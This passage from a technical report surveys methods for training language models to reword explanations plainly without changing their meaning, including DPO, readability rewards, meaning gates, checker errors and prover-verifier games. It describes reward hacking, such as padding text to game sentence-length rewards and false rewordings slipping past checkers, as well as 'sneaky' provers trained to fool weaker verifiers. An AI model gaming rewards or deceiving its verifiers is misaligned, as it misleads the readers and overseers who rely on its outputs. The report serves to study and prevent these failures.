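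The numbers in the table satisfy this equation. At a beta of 1, the right-hand side is ln(0.41/0.30) − ln(0.25/0.10), which equals −0.6 when the probabilities are not rounded. A's score of 1.2 minus B's score of 1.8 is also −0.6.

DPO puts the policy in training, π, in the place of π*. If an expert labels A as better than B, the loss is

loss = −ln(sigmoid(beta × ln(π(A) / ref(A)) − beta × ln(π(B) / ref(B))))

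Training begins with the policy equal to the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln(2), or 0.69, whatever the two rewordings are. Suppose training raises the probability of A from 0.30 to 0.40 and lowers that of B from 0.10 to 0.05. With a beta of 1, the predicted chance that A wins is 0.73 and the loss is 0.32. With a beta of 0.1, the same change gives a chance of only 0.52, so the policy has to move much further from the reference model to fit the label.

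As in reward model training, a pair gets more weight when the policy still ranks it wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weighting could make the model degenerate.

The method takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but the loss can improve even as the policy becomes less likely to write A, which matters for accuracy. This happens because the loss depends on how A's probability changes relative to B's. If A fell from 0.30 to 0.15 and B from 0.10 to 0.02, the loss would still improve. The lost probability would move to other texts, possibly rewordings that nobody compared. Lambert says that both probabilities often fall in practice. A falling loss is therefore no evidence that the policy writes more texts like A, and the team has to read fresh samples to find out.

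DPO also inherits every flaw in the comparisons. Trained on the hurried raters' choices, it moves towards the same policies as those in the table. It gives the team no separate score to inspect or correct before training, although the two logarithms can serve as a rough score afterwards.

### How the methods compare

The early results favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare each method's summaries of forum posts with reference summaries. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons against the reference summaries and PPO 26%. The models had at most 6 billion parameters.

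Ahmadian and colleagues tested more methods the following year. Their table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's text to the text already in the dataset. Pythia and Llama are the language models they started from.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| Rejection sampling, four samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
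| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The PPO figures probably understate what the algorithm can do. On the Llama dialogue task, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. Such short answers suggest that the PPO run went wrong, though that also supports the complaint that PPO is hard to tune. The researchers used no human judges for these results and say they did not study over-optimisation.

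Later comparisons slightly favour reinforcement learning. Lambert concludes from several reports that DPO and its relatives come out "a hair behind". *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, cites one study in which better comparison data brought an 8% improvement, while PPO's lead over DPO was 2.5%. It estimates that training with PPO costs four to eight times as much. By default it recommends SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and corrects for length. Lambert finds methods of that kind more sensitive to their settings, and a team training a model to reword explanations would also lose the comparison with a model that was accurate to begin with.

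So the choice of algorithm probably matters less than the comparisons. None of these experiments involved rewording, and a method that wins on general preference doesn't necessarily preserve meaning better.

### What developers used in 2025 and 2026

Most of the evidence about current practice comes from developers who publish their training methods. The companies behind the most widely used assistants have not released full details, though Lambert believes that models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training.

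The largest change since InstructGPT is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the check takes almost no resources, gives the same result every time, and leaves fewer loopholes than a learned reward. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says Mellum 2's developers chose this method over RLHF because every prompt in their training data had an unambiguous automatic check, so they did not need a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". They used a variation of GRPO.

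Other developers combine the two kinds of reward. Lambert describes how the order and proportions have changed:

- **Tülu 3 (2024)** imitated about a million examples, then trained on about a million preference pairs with DPO, and finished with a small run on checked answers that used about 10,000 prompts.
- **DeepSeek R1 (2025)** put large-scale training on checked reasoning problems near the start. After a round of rejection sampling and fine-tuning, a final stage mixed checked answers with reward models for general preferences.
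- **Several 2026 models**, including Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, trained nine or more specialist models and then taught a single model to match each specialist on text that it wrote itself.

GRPO has spread along with rewards based on checking answers, but it also works with learned rewards. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that GRPO brought the model closer to human preferences and improved benchmark results.

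The preferences in these recipes often don't come from people. Tülu 3's pairs relied on AI judgements. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 went further, pairing an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a much smaller Qwen model and treating the larger model's answer as the better one. Their results support the view that a clear difference within each pair matters more than which models wrote it. This is encouraging for a team that wants to plant errors in rewordings, but a "preference" stage may therefore contain hardly any human judgement. RLHF in the strict sense now seems to be one method among several, used mainly where nobody can write an automatic check for the answers.

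A program can check whether a reworded explanation keeps a figure, but not whether a patient will find it clear. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes an intermediate approach, in which an AI judge gives yes-or-no verdicts against a rubric during training, and their weighted sum is the reward. Because the reward doesn't come from human comparisons, this isn't RLHF.

Some practices from checked-answer training are risky to copy in RLHF. *AgentMath* (2025) leaves out the KL penalty so that the model can explore more, and Lambert says that many developers of reasoning models have done the same. This may be harmless when the check is reliable, but with the hurried raters' scores, removing the penalty by setting beta to zero would make the policy write B every time.

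Rewarding a model for checked answers can also teach it to ignore instructions about presentation. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, rewarding answers that it put in a box. Before training, when asked to mark its answers with hash signs instead, the model did so in about 95% of responses. That share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five training runs and rose slightly in the fifth. A rewording model is mainly meant to present things as the reader asks, so a team that starts from a heavily trained reasoning model should test early whether it still follows such instructions.

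### Choosing a method

For a team that wants to reword explanations, the decision depends mostly on what it already has.

- **A reward model that nobody has tested:** use best-of-n with a few values of n and have experts read the winners. It is also a reasonable permanent choice when requests are few and waiting is acceptable.
- **A fixed set of good comparisons and a small budget:** use DPO. Lambert suggests that most people begin with this family of methods, and quick runs leave time to improve the data.
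- **A reward model that has passed its tests, and many source explanations without labels:** use RLOO, or GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Either can learn from sources that no rater has seen.
- **Engineers who already run PPO well:** use PPO. Otherwise the value model is hard to justify for short texts that get a single score at the end.

Whichever training method the team uses, it should keep the KL penalty and try several values of beta. Experts should then check fresh rewordings from each run against their sources. The team should choose the run that does best on those checks, because the run with the highest average reward may be the one that produces B.

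## Rewards for plainer wording that keeps the meaning

Before training a model to reword explanations, a team should test how well an existing model does it when prompted. The prompted model is a strong baseline that any trained model has to beat.

### What a prompted model can do

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) turned technical explanations of predictions into plain sentences. The explanations came from SHAP, a standard method that estimates how much each fact about a case raised or lowered a prediction. For a predicted house price, one entry listed the living area as 2,090 square feet and its contribution as $16,382.07. GPT-4o rewrote this as a sentence stating that the living space increases the predicted price by about $16,400.

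A second GPT-4o prompt, the grader, scored each text for accuracy, completeness and fluency, and a formula scored conciseness, with up to 4 points for each quality. Fluency here meant closeness to a style that the user had shown in examples. With no examples in the prompt, the texts scored 4 for accuracy and completeness but only 2.5 for fluency and 0.9 for conciseness. Even without training, adding one hand-written example raised fluency to 3.6 and conciseness to 3.7 but lowered accuracy to 3.3. Adding three more examples, which the model had written and the grader had approved, brought accuracy back to 3.8. The paper's breakdown by dataset gives an average accuracy of only about 3.2 for the same settings, so the recovery may be smaller.

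The grader agreed with human accuracy labels on 96% of 50 test texts. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers adjusted the grader's prompt until it did well on those same texts. An early version regularly missed errors where a text gave the right number for a contribution but the wrong direction. The "90%" in rewording B of the positive test result is a similar error.

The final version of the grader still had trouble with some datasets. It marked down a correct text about a mushroom and gave no accuracy points to any text in one set about PDF files. Those texts used words like "larger", and the grader had no information about typical file sizes. By a strict definition of meaning preservation, the low scores for the PDF texts were justified, because "larger" adds a claim missing from the original explanation. Zytek and colleagues did not test whether the texts helped anyone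 make a decision.

Prompts can also include human feedback. In *ICLEF*, Saakyan and Muresan (2023) asked ChatGPT to list what makes a sentence informal and then rewrite it formally. A linguist reviewed 50 samples in two or three hours and found serious errors in about 56% of the explanations of informality. One explanation listed "I would" as abbreviated language. The researchers put 35 expert corrections into the prompt of another ChatGPT model, which acted as a critic. It removed doubtful items from about 30% of nearly 10,000 explanations. Experts judged 87% of the resulting explanations of informality acceptable, though two of the three judges had also worked on the corrections. The experts accepted only 77% of the formal paraphrases, which the critic had not edited.

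This method uses human feedback without a reward, so it isn't RLHF, but collecting 35 corrections takes far less work than collecting thousands of comparisons. Saakyan and Muresan also fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters on the corrected data. An expert preferred the best small model to ChatGPT with one example in its prompt, 53% to 42%. With ten examples, ChatGPT led 49% to 43%. The explanations in this study describe changes of style, which are easier to check against a sentence than the reasons for a prediction.

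One reason to train a model is that a hospital may want a small one that runs on its own computers. The 7-billion-parameter model that Zytek and colleagues tried matched the style well but didn't always interpret the input correctly. Prompted models are also inconsistent in how much they simplify. In *Enhancing Accessibility of Medical Texts through Large Language Model-Driven Plain Language Adaptation* (2026), most models without fine-tuning oversimplified medical texts, which risked losing some detail, and fine-tuning on texts by experts made the models simplify to more similar degrees. Saving money is rarely a reason to train, since writing and grading a text in *Explingo* cost less than half a cent.

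### A reward for common words and short sentences

In *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2B, a small model with about two billion parameters, to rewrite scientific abstracts for people without a college degree. They started from a version that had already learned to imitate the "significance statements" in the journal *PNAS*, short texts that accompany each paper and address scientists from other fields. The training set contained 3,030 pairs of abstracts and statements.

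The statements were poor examples of plain writing. The researchers measured difficulty with the Automated Readability Index, which uses word and sentence length to estimate the years of schooling a reader needs. The abstracts averaged 18.9 and the statements 18.1, and the statements used slightly less common words. After learning to imitate the statements, the model scored 15.5, mainly because it wrote shorter sentences. Its text was still at college level and kept many technical terms.

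Reinforcement learning offered a way past the examples. The reward has two parts, and a few lines of code compute both:

- **Word frequency.** A word's score is the natural logarithm of how often it appears per billion words of English Wikipedia. "Big" scores 11.8 and "colossal" 7.3, which makes "big" about 90 times as common. For rare words, a statistical model estimates the frequency from length and spelling. Only the part above 10 counts towards the reward, so "big" earns 1.8 and "colossal" earns nothing.
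- **Sentence length.** The program deducts points in proportion to the average number of words per sentence.

In the best run, word frequency had a weight of 4 and sentence length a weight of 0.2. (The paper's text swaps the two at one point, but its table is correct.) Raising the average word score by 0.5 added 2 points to the reward, as much as cutting ten words from the average sentence.

The researchers trained the model with PPO and a KL penalty. The penalty mattered more than usual because neither part of the reward depends on the abstract, so a model could score well with any string of common words. Wang and colleagues give "is is is" as an example of what it might produce without the penalty.

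#### Why they did without human raters

The researchers considered having people rank texts by difficulty, as in RLHF, but decided against it because human rankings, though of high quality, would be much more expensive than a formula. They also argued that readability is more tangible than "human preference" and therefore easier to measure.

The first reason is sound, but the second is doubtful. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight readability measures with human judgements of plain-language summaries. Most correlated poorly, including the popular Flesch-Kincaid grade level, another formula based on sentence length and word length. The best language model they tested as a judge reached a correlation of 0.56. In *Readability Reconsidered* (2025), the best model-based measure reached 0.73. A reward model trained on readers' comparisons might do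 better than these measures for those readers, but the abstract study did not test this.

#### What the training changed

The table shows averages for the test abstracts, except in the first two rows, which cover the whole collection. A higher word score means more common words.

| Text | Grade-level index | Words per sentence | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 18.9 | 25.4 | 12.0 |
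| Significance statements | 18.1 | 23.9 | 11.9 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 15.5 | 20.6 | 11.9 |
| After reinforcement learning on the index alone | 12.6 | 16.4 | 12.0 |
| After reinforcement learning on both parts | 12.5 | 17.7 | 12.4 |

An index of about 13 corresponds to the end of high school. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the improvement from imitation. The last two rows have almost the same index, but training on the index alone mainly shortened sentences. The two-part reward also led the model to choose words that were on average about 1.6 times as common as the fine-tuned model's, which is what a reader stuck on a technical term needs.

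Training on the index was also unstable. In pilot runs the model sometimes shrank a whole abstract to a single sentence, and the 12.6 in the table comes from a version saved before training broke down. The two-part reward had similar trouble when the researchers raised the weight on sentence length to 0.5, because the model learned to lower the average by adding short, uninformative phrases such as "All rights reserved". The researchers avoided the worst of this by keeping the version from just before each run deteriorated, so the result depends on stopping at the right time.

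In the three rewordings of the test result, sentences average 11.4 words in A, 10.8 in B and 22 in C. Rewarding short sentences would steer the model away from C, which is technical, but it would also slightly favour B over A, even though B misstates the patient's risk.

#### How they checked the meaning

Wang and colleagues concluded that their model kept the facts straight. They had two kinds of evidence, and neither is strong.

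The first was BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are. It hardly changed, from 0.64 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.63 for the best reinforcement learning run. But the researchers compared the outputs with the significance statements, which weren't meant to repeat everything in the abstracts. Changing one number would also barely affect a score averaged over whole texts.

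Second, three of the authors closely read 5% of the outputs, or ten abstracts per model, and found no invented facts. That is encouraging, but with only ten abstracts per model, by the usual statistical standard, up to about one in four of a model's abstracts could still contain invented facts. The authors reported no measure of their agreement and later acknowledged that they should have included one for two of the three qualities they rated.

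The annotators also found accuracy hard to judge outside their own fields. One abstract reported that zinc ions inhibit the outward movement of a particular sensor in a cell channel. The model wrote, "At high levels, it also prevents the channel's parts from moving." The annotators weren't sure whether dropping "outward" distorted the finding, and they prioritized overall similarity for a general audience. By the strict definition, dropping "outward" and replacing "inhibits" with "prevents" both change the claim, and a specialist would probably have noticed both changes.

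### Aiming for a requested level

A text can be too simple for its reader. A nurse, for example, may find a text for 11-year-olds tedious and short on detail. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* accounted for this in its human evaluation of 60 texts by having raters mark grammar that was too simple for the target level, as well as grammar that was too advanced.

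Ribeiro, Bansal and Dreyer (2023), in *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels*, built the target into the reward. They used Flesch Reading Ease, a formula that gives easier texts higher scores, and trained a model to summarise news articles at whatever score the user requested:

reward = exp(−(actual score − requested score)² / (2 × 10²))

A summary that hits the target gets a reward of 1. The reward falls to 0.61 for a miss of 10 points in either direction, 0.14 for 20 points and 0.01 for 30 points.

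The method moved the readability scores as intended, but at the easiest level people found the summaries little easier to read and much less informative. When the researchers requested a score of 90, a level for 11-year-olds, the average rose from 67.6 after supervised fine-tuning to 77.8 after reinforcement learning. They then asked crowdworkers to pick the most and least readable of three summaries, and the most and least informative. From these choices they calculated ratings similar to chess ratings, starting at 25. For the easiest level, reinforcement learning raised the readability rating from 33.4 to 34.7, a difference well within the margin of error, while the informativeness rating fell from 21.2 to 7.9.

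A slower method without reinforcement learning came closer to the target. Before choosing each word, the program looked ahead at likely continuations and favoured those with the right readability. At the easiest level it reached a readability score of 83.2, with an informativeness rating of 16.3. A team that needs only a few rewordings could try this before training anything.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-RLRC-LaySum at BioLaySumm*, adapted the same reward to summaries of biomedical papers for the public. The reward formula they print does the opposite of what they intended, giving zero when the text hits the target and approaching 1 as it moves away. This may be only a printing error, but it makes their result hard to interpret. The summaries' average grade level was 12.70, compared with 12.84 for the plain model they started from, so the reward made little visible difference. Ji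 and colleagues also claim better factual accuracy, but both measures of it in their table are slightly lower than the plain model's.

*RephQA* (2025) found a larger gain in readability but a clearer drop in accuracy. It used readability as the reward in GRPO for models that answer public-health questions. A variant that assigned more of the reward or penalty to technical terms lowered the answers' grade level by 41.4% on average. Accuracy often fell, especially on factual questions and requests for advice.

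All the rewards in these studies are automatic, so none of this work is RLHF. *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* trains on preferences, but language models supplied them. In a rare example of training on the intended readers' own choices, Gao and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train a German simplifier on the preferences of people with intellectual disabilities. Similar work on patient leaflets or tutoring is hard to find, though it may well exist. The evidence that readability rewards damage content therefore comes almost entirely from studies that used formulas as rewards. A reward based on readers' comparisons might do less damage, though readers who never see the source would still overlook omissions.

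### Adding a reward for meaning

Rewarding plain wording alone can lead a model to drop content, so researchers also reward it for keeping the content. They have combined the two rewards in several ways, and the choice affects how easily a clear but false text can get a high reward.

#### Weighted sums

*Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used a weighted sum of automatic rewards for simplicity, relevance to the original sentence and fluency. A weighted sum is easy to compute and adjust, but good style can make up for poor accuracy.

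In *Explingo*, the total score placed texts with low accuracy marks above texts with perfect ones. Texts about one set of mushrooms averaged 1.8 out of 4 for accuracy but 12.3 out of 16 overall. Texts that GPT-4o wrote without examples had perfect marks for accuracy and completeness but totalled only 11.3, because they were wordy and in the wrong style. Some of the low accuracy marks were the grader's mistakes, but the total would rank the texts in the same order even if those marks were correct. Zytek and colleagues suggest hiding any text whose total falls below a threshold. This could still let inaccurate texts through, so a team that cares about meaning should set a separate threshold for accuracy.

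A weighted sum also doesn't help if its meaning score measures the wrong thing. Ribeiro and colleagues combined their readability reward with BERTScore similarity between the summary and the article, giving similarity a weight of 0.35 or 0.65, and also trained on similarity alone. The summaries became more similar to the articles, but in every case a separate factual consistency score stayed at 0.64 or 0.65, where it had been with the readability reward alone.

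#### Products and guardrails

Multiplying the scores for the parts of a reward makes it harder for high scores to offset a low one. *Keep it Simple* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) used this method with automatic rewards to train GPT-2 to simplify news paragraphs. Each score lies between 0 and 1, so a text that scores close to zero on any part scores close to zero overall.

In the section on reward models, A scored 1 for meaning and 0.6 for appeal, B scored 0.1 and 0.9, and C scored 1 and 0.1. Multiplying each pair gives 0.6 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.1 for C, which is the right order. But this order depends on B scoring only 0.1 for meaning. B shares its subject and many of its words with the source, so a loose similarity measure might give it 0.7. Its product would then be 0.63, higher than A's.

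Laban and colleagues used a more demanding test of meaning than similarity. A program blanks out about 40% of the original paragraph's words, including all those that carry content, and a second model tries to fill them in after reading the simplified version. The more blanks it fills correctly, the more of the content has survived. When they trained without this test, the simplifying model learned to drop facts, and in one example it left Mars out of a story about a Mars rover. B would score lower on this test because a reader of B can't recover the 1% or the 9%.

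The test checks for lost content, so it can miss false additions. For those, *Keep it Simple* has a guardrail that sets the whole reward to zero if the simplified text contains a named entity, such as a person or a city, that is not in the original. The researchers knew the rule was crude, since a human writer might reasonably replace "La Paz" with "Bolivia", but they found that when a model introduced a new name, it was usually wrong.

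A second guardrail rejects any text shorter than 0.6 times or longer than 1.5 times the original. In the researchers' news data, 98 per cent of human simplifications fell within that range. The source explanation of the positive test has 35 words. A, which spells out the calculation for a patient, has 57 words, or 1.63 times as many, so the rule would reject it. The rule would accept B at 1.23 and C at 0.63. The researchers note that the limits can change with the application, and an explanation for a beginner often has to be longer than the original.

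### Working through a gate

A gate applies a large penalty when a checker finds that a rewording has changed the source's meaning, and otherwise leaves the reward unchanged. The checker, which might be an AI judge with a list of the source's claims, compares each rewording with the source. The reward model can then keep learning clarity from readers' comparisons.

Setting the reward to zero, as *Keep it Simple* does, works only because its rewards are never negative. Scores from a reward model trained on comparisons have no natural zero, so those in the running example could be −0.8 for A, −0.2 for B and −1.7 for C. Setting B's score to zero would then make it the highest of the three. With this kind of reward model, the gate should subtract a fixed amount instead.

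Suppose the reward subtracts 1 for each claim that a rewording alters or drops. B alters or drops three of the source's four claims, so its score falls from 1.8 to −1.2, while A stays at 1.2 and C at 0.3.

The best policy again weights each text by its probability under the reference model times exp(score/beta). At a beta of 0.2:

- A's weight is 0.3 × exp(6), or about 121.
- B's weight is 0.1 × exp(−6), or about 0.0002.
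- C's weight is 0.6 × exp(1.5), or about 2.7.

A gets 121 / 123.7, or about 98% of the total, and C gets nearly all the rest. Without the gate, the same beta gave B 87%. At a beta of 1, the gated policy would write A only 54% of the time and C 44%, because the stronger KL penalty keeps it closer to the reference model. A weaker penalty helps the patient when the reward ranks the right text first, but it did harm when the reward was the raters' scores alone.

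The deduction has to exceed the lead that a false text can gain through style. B leads A by 0.6, so at a beta of 0.2 a deduction of 0.5 would still leave B at 35%, while a deduction of 1 would reduce it to about 4%. The reward model's gaps vary between sources, so the team should measure them on its own data before choosing the deduction.

There is little direct evidence of how well gates work for plainer wording. The closest is a study of clinical summaries. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) used GRPO with an automatic reward for making claims that the source supports and for covering what matters. Both improved on two test datasets, and adding a simple gate gave similar final results with fewer passes through the training data. But clinical notes don't have to be easy for patients to read, so the study didn't test whether a gate preserves meaning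 when simplicity is strongly rewarded.

### When the checker is wrong

The 98% figure assumes the checker makes no errors. Whether errors follow a pattern matters more than how often they occur.

Suppose the checker misses one B in ten at random. Each B then has a 90% chance of losing 3 points, so B's average score is −0.9, and the best policy at a beta of 0.2 writes it less than once in 100,000 texts. Now suppose the checker still misses one B in ten, but the ones it misses are always those that word the false claim in a particular way. These make up only 1% of the reference model's texts, but they keep their full score of 1.8, so the best policy writes them 40% of the time.

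The table gives the best policy at a beta of 0.2 for several checkers.

| Checker | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 87% | under 1% |
| Always right | 98% | almost never | 2% |
| Misses a tenth of Bs at random | 98% | almost never | 2% |
| Always misses one wording, a tenth of all Bs | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Flags A and passes B | almost never | 99.7% | under 1% |
| Flags both A and B | almost never | almost never | over 99.9% |

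The last two rows show false alarms, with a deduction of 3 for each text that the checker flags. A checker that only compared numbers would flag A and pass B, which would produce a worse policy than having no gate. A checker that flagged every departure from the source's wording would leave the patient with C. False alarms teach the model to stop explaining, and they are easy to overlook because people rarely complain about a warning that seems cautious.

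An overall accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds of error a checker misses. In its test, the *Explingo* grader caught 15 of 16 inaccurate texts and wrongly rejected 1 of 34 accurate ones. Fifty examples are too few to tell whether that miss rate is harmless, because that depends on what kind of text the grader misses. A team should therefore test its checker on each type of planted error separately, as it would a reward model. It should also include correct rewordings that introduce new numbers or everyday comparisons, since a strict checker is likely to reject these.

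Testing the checker before training isn't enough, because optimisation changes which texts reach it. A wording that appeared once in a hundred outputs at the start may be common by the end, as in the fourth row, and every copy will have passed the gate. An expert will therefore learn most from reading the trained policy's high-scoring outputs that passed the checker. If the same false phrase appears in several of them, the team can add it to the checker's tests and train again from the reference model.

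## Rewards for explanations a reader can check

A patient at home usually has a rewording but no source to compare it with. Suppose the rewording is the single sentence "A positive result means about a 9% chance of having the disease." Changing 9% to 90% would leave the sentence just as short and plain, with nearly the same score on readability formulas. Nothing in either version helps the patient decide which is true.

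Rewording A takes longer to read, but the patient can check it by redoing the calculation from its counts. If someone changed the conclusion to 90%, it would no longer match the counts. She still has to trust the three figures the counts are based on.

Checkability is how reliably a less capable reader or model can tell from an explanation whether its conclusion is right. It is separate from meaning preservation. The source explanation gives three figures and then its conclusion, without the steps between them, so a rewording could keep its meaning perfectly and be just as hard to check. A is easier to check because it supplies those steps.

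### A small verifier and a deceptive prover

Rewarding a model only for right answers can make its explanations harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school arithmetic problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the model often got wrong.

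The researchers then tried a training game with two kinds of player. A prover writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. In the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by the computing used in pretraining. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem until it tends to score the correct ones higher. The loss is the one used for reward models, but the labels come from a program that compares final answers with known ones.
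2. The prover trains against that verifier with PPO. Its prompt assigns it one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for convincing, correct solutions, and in the "sneaky" role for convincing, incorrect ones.

The new solutions are then added to the verifier's training data, and both models start the next round from their original weights. The next verifier can therefore train on the sneaky solutions that exposed weaknesses in the previous one.

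The reward depends on how far a solution's verifier score is above the average for its group. If four solutions to one problem score 2, 1, 0 and −1, the average is 0.5, so the first solution is 1.5 above it.

| Solution | Score minus average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, most convincing | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
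| Correct, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, least convincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a fairly convincing wrong solution is penalised less than an unconvincing correct one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this because training went better when the reward put being convincing ahead of being correct. When the reward put correctness first, the helpful and sneaky solutions stayed easy to tell apart by style, and the researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of the errors. A team that plants errors in rewordings runs the same risk if the altered texts differ in style from the correct ones.

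Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. One late solution, about the cost of paint, is correct except that it divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the buyers pay for four gallons instead of three.

#### What happened to human checkers

In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements. As training went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, these solutions were only as easy to check as those of the starting model, which had been trained to imitate human-written mathematics, but the prover solved many more problems.

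The evidence about deception is weaker. People caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, but this result comes from a pilot study with ten contractors. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their answers.

The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check, but it was less accurate than the model trained only for right answers. The researchers call this loss a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

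The size of the verifier, which stands in for the reader, also affected what the prover learned to write. With a verifier a tenth the size of the one in the main experiment, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers had not tuned every setting, so both sizes might work better with more tuning.

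### Splitting the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues had used a single text both to work out the answer and to justify it to a weaker reader, and they suspected that this was too much for one text. They suggested letting one model reason in any form and training a second to turn that reasoning into a clear proof. Kim and Lee built this system, and their second model, the translator, is a rewording model.

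The solver, Llama-2-7b-chat, was trained first, using RLOO with a reward of 1 for each correct final answer, and then kept fixed. The translator started from the same Llama model. It received a problem and the solver's solution, and wrote a step-by-step version meant to be easy to check. The verifier, Qwen2-1.5B, received the problem and the translator's version. Half of the 16,000 training problems were used for the verifier and half for the other two models. The checkability training ran for eight rounds.

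The translator also has two roles. In the "faithful" role, it must keep the solver's final answer. In the "sneaky" role, it must argue for a wrong answer, and its prompt includes the right answer so that it can avoid giving it. Kim and Lee use "faithful" to mean only that the final answers match, which is a much weaker requirement than either faithfulness or meaning preservation as this report defines them.

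The translator writes four versions of each solution. A version gets −2 if its answer breaks the rule for its role, or if its verifier score is no better than the group's average. Otherwise, its reward is its verifier score, rescaled within the group the way GRPO rescales rewards. If the solver was wrong, the faithful role gets the negative of this reward, so a very persuasive restatement of a wrong answer is penalized more than one that scores barely above average.

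#### Completeness, soundness and the theorem

Two conditions together define checkability in this work:

- **Completeness:** whenever the translation's answer is correct, the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every text whose answer is wrong, including texts that the translator would never write.

If the patient is the verifier, completeness means that she accepts A, and soundness means that she rejects B and any other argument for 90%. Kirchner and colleagues also required the prover to be right every time. Kim and Lee dropped that condition because a translator that keeps the solver's answer must sometimes restate a wrong answer.

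In their game, the verifier commits to a way of judging and the translators then choose their best replies. According to their theorem, the game is in equilibrium (no player can gain by changing its behaviour) exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier meets both conditions.

The proof relies on checking whether any player could gain by changing its strategy. If the verifier gave any credit to a text with a wrong answer, the sneaky translator would switch to that text, and the verifier would lose accuracy. A verifier that moves first can avoid this loss by judging perfectly, so in equilibrium it gives wrong answers no credit. A faithful translator that changed the solver's answer could always gain by restoring it, because any text that follows its role gets a higher reward than any text that doesn't.

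However, the theorem doesn't guarantee a good explanation. A perfect verifier could solve every problem itself and accept "168" with no working. Both conditions would hold, but a weaker reader would have nothing to check. In practice, training rewards the translator for showing its steps only if the verifier can't judge the answer without them, which fits the earlier finding that a verifier as large as the prover led to poor legibility.

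#### Accuracy kept, readability untested

On 1,024 test problems, the untrained Llama model got 9.6% right and the trained solver got 57.0%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and accuracy after translation was 56.9%, about one problem fewer. A baseline with a single prover trained to solve and explain at once got 22.3%.

These figures show that the split can avoid the loss of accuracy, but the translator keeps the answer mostly by copying it, because its prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The baseline was Kim and Lee's own altered version of the 2024 method, and its prover had to write the proof without reasoning beforehand. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this restriction may be another main cause of the baseline's low score. The gap between 22.3% and 56.9% therefore can't all be credited to the split.

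Nobody tested whether people found the translations easier to check. Kim and Lee observe that the texts became shorter and more structured, but one of their printed samples shows that this doesn't always make a solution easy to check. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translation lists 42, calculates 3 × 42 = 126, and then gives 168 as its answer, without the final addition that the translator included before any checkability training. The sneaky translation has the same two steps but gives 126 as its answer. A reader who compares the two has to do the missing sum herself.

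The models were also small and old by 2026 standards. Conclusions in school arithmetic are unusually easy to check because each problem has one known answer. Most explanations written for patients or colleagues don't have a single known answer to check against.

Checking only the final answer is not enough for rewording in general. It would catch B, which ends with 90% instead of 9%, but it would pass this version: "The test gives a false alarm in 9% of healthy people, so your chance of being ill is about 9%." The conclusion is right only because the two percentages happen to be equal, and a patient who learned this reasoning would misinterpret the next test result. A team would also have to check the individual claims, for instance with the gate described earlier.

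### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

An explanation of a model's behavior can be judged by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next, a property called simulatability. This can serve as a reward if a second model, the simulator, reads the explanation and tries to predict the first model's output.

#### Explanations that give away the answer

The obvious shortcut is to state the output in the explanation. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied this with T5 language models that answered multiple-choice questions and explained their choices. When asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, the model chose "exhaustion" and explained that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. A simulator can guess the answer from that explanation without knowing much about the model.

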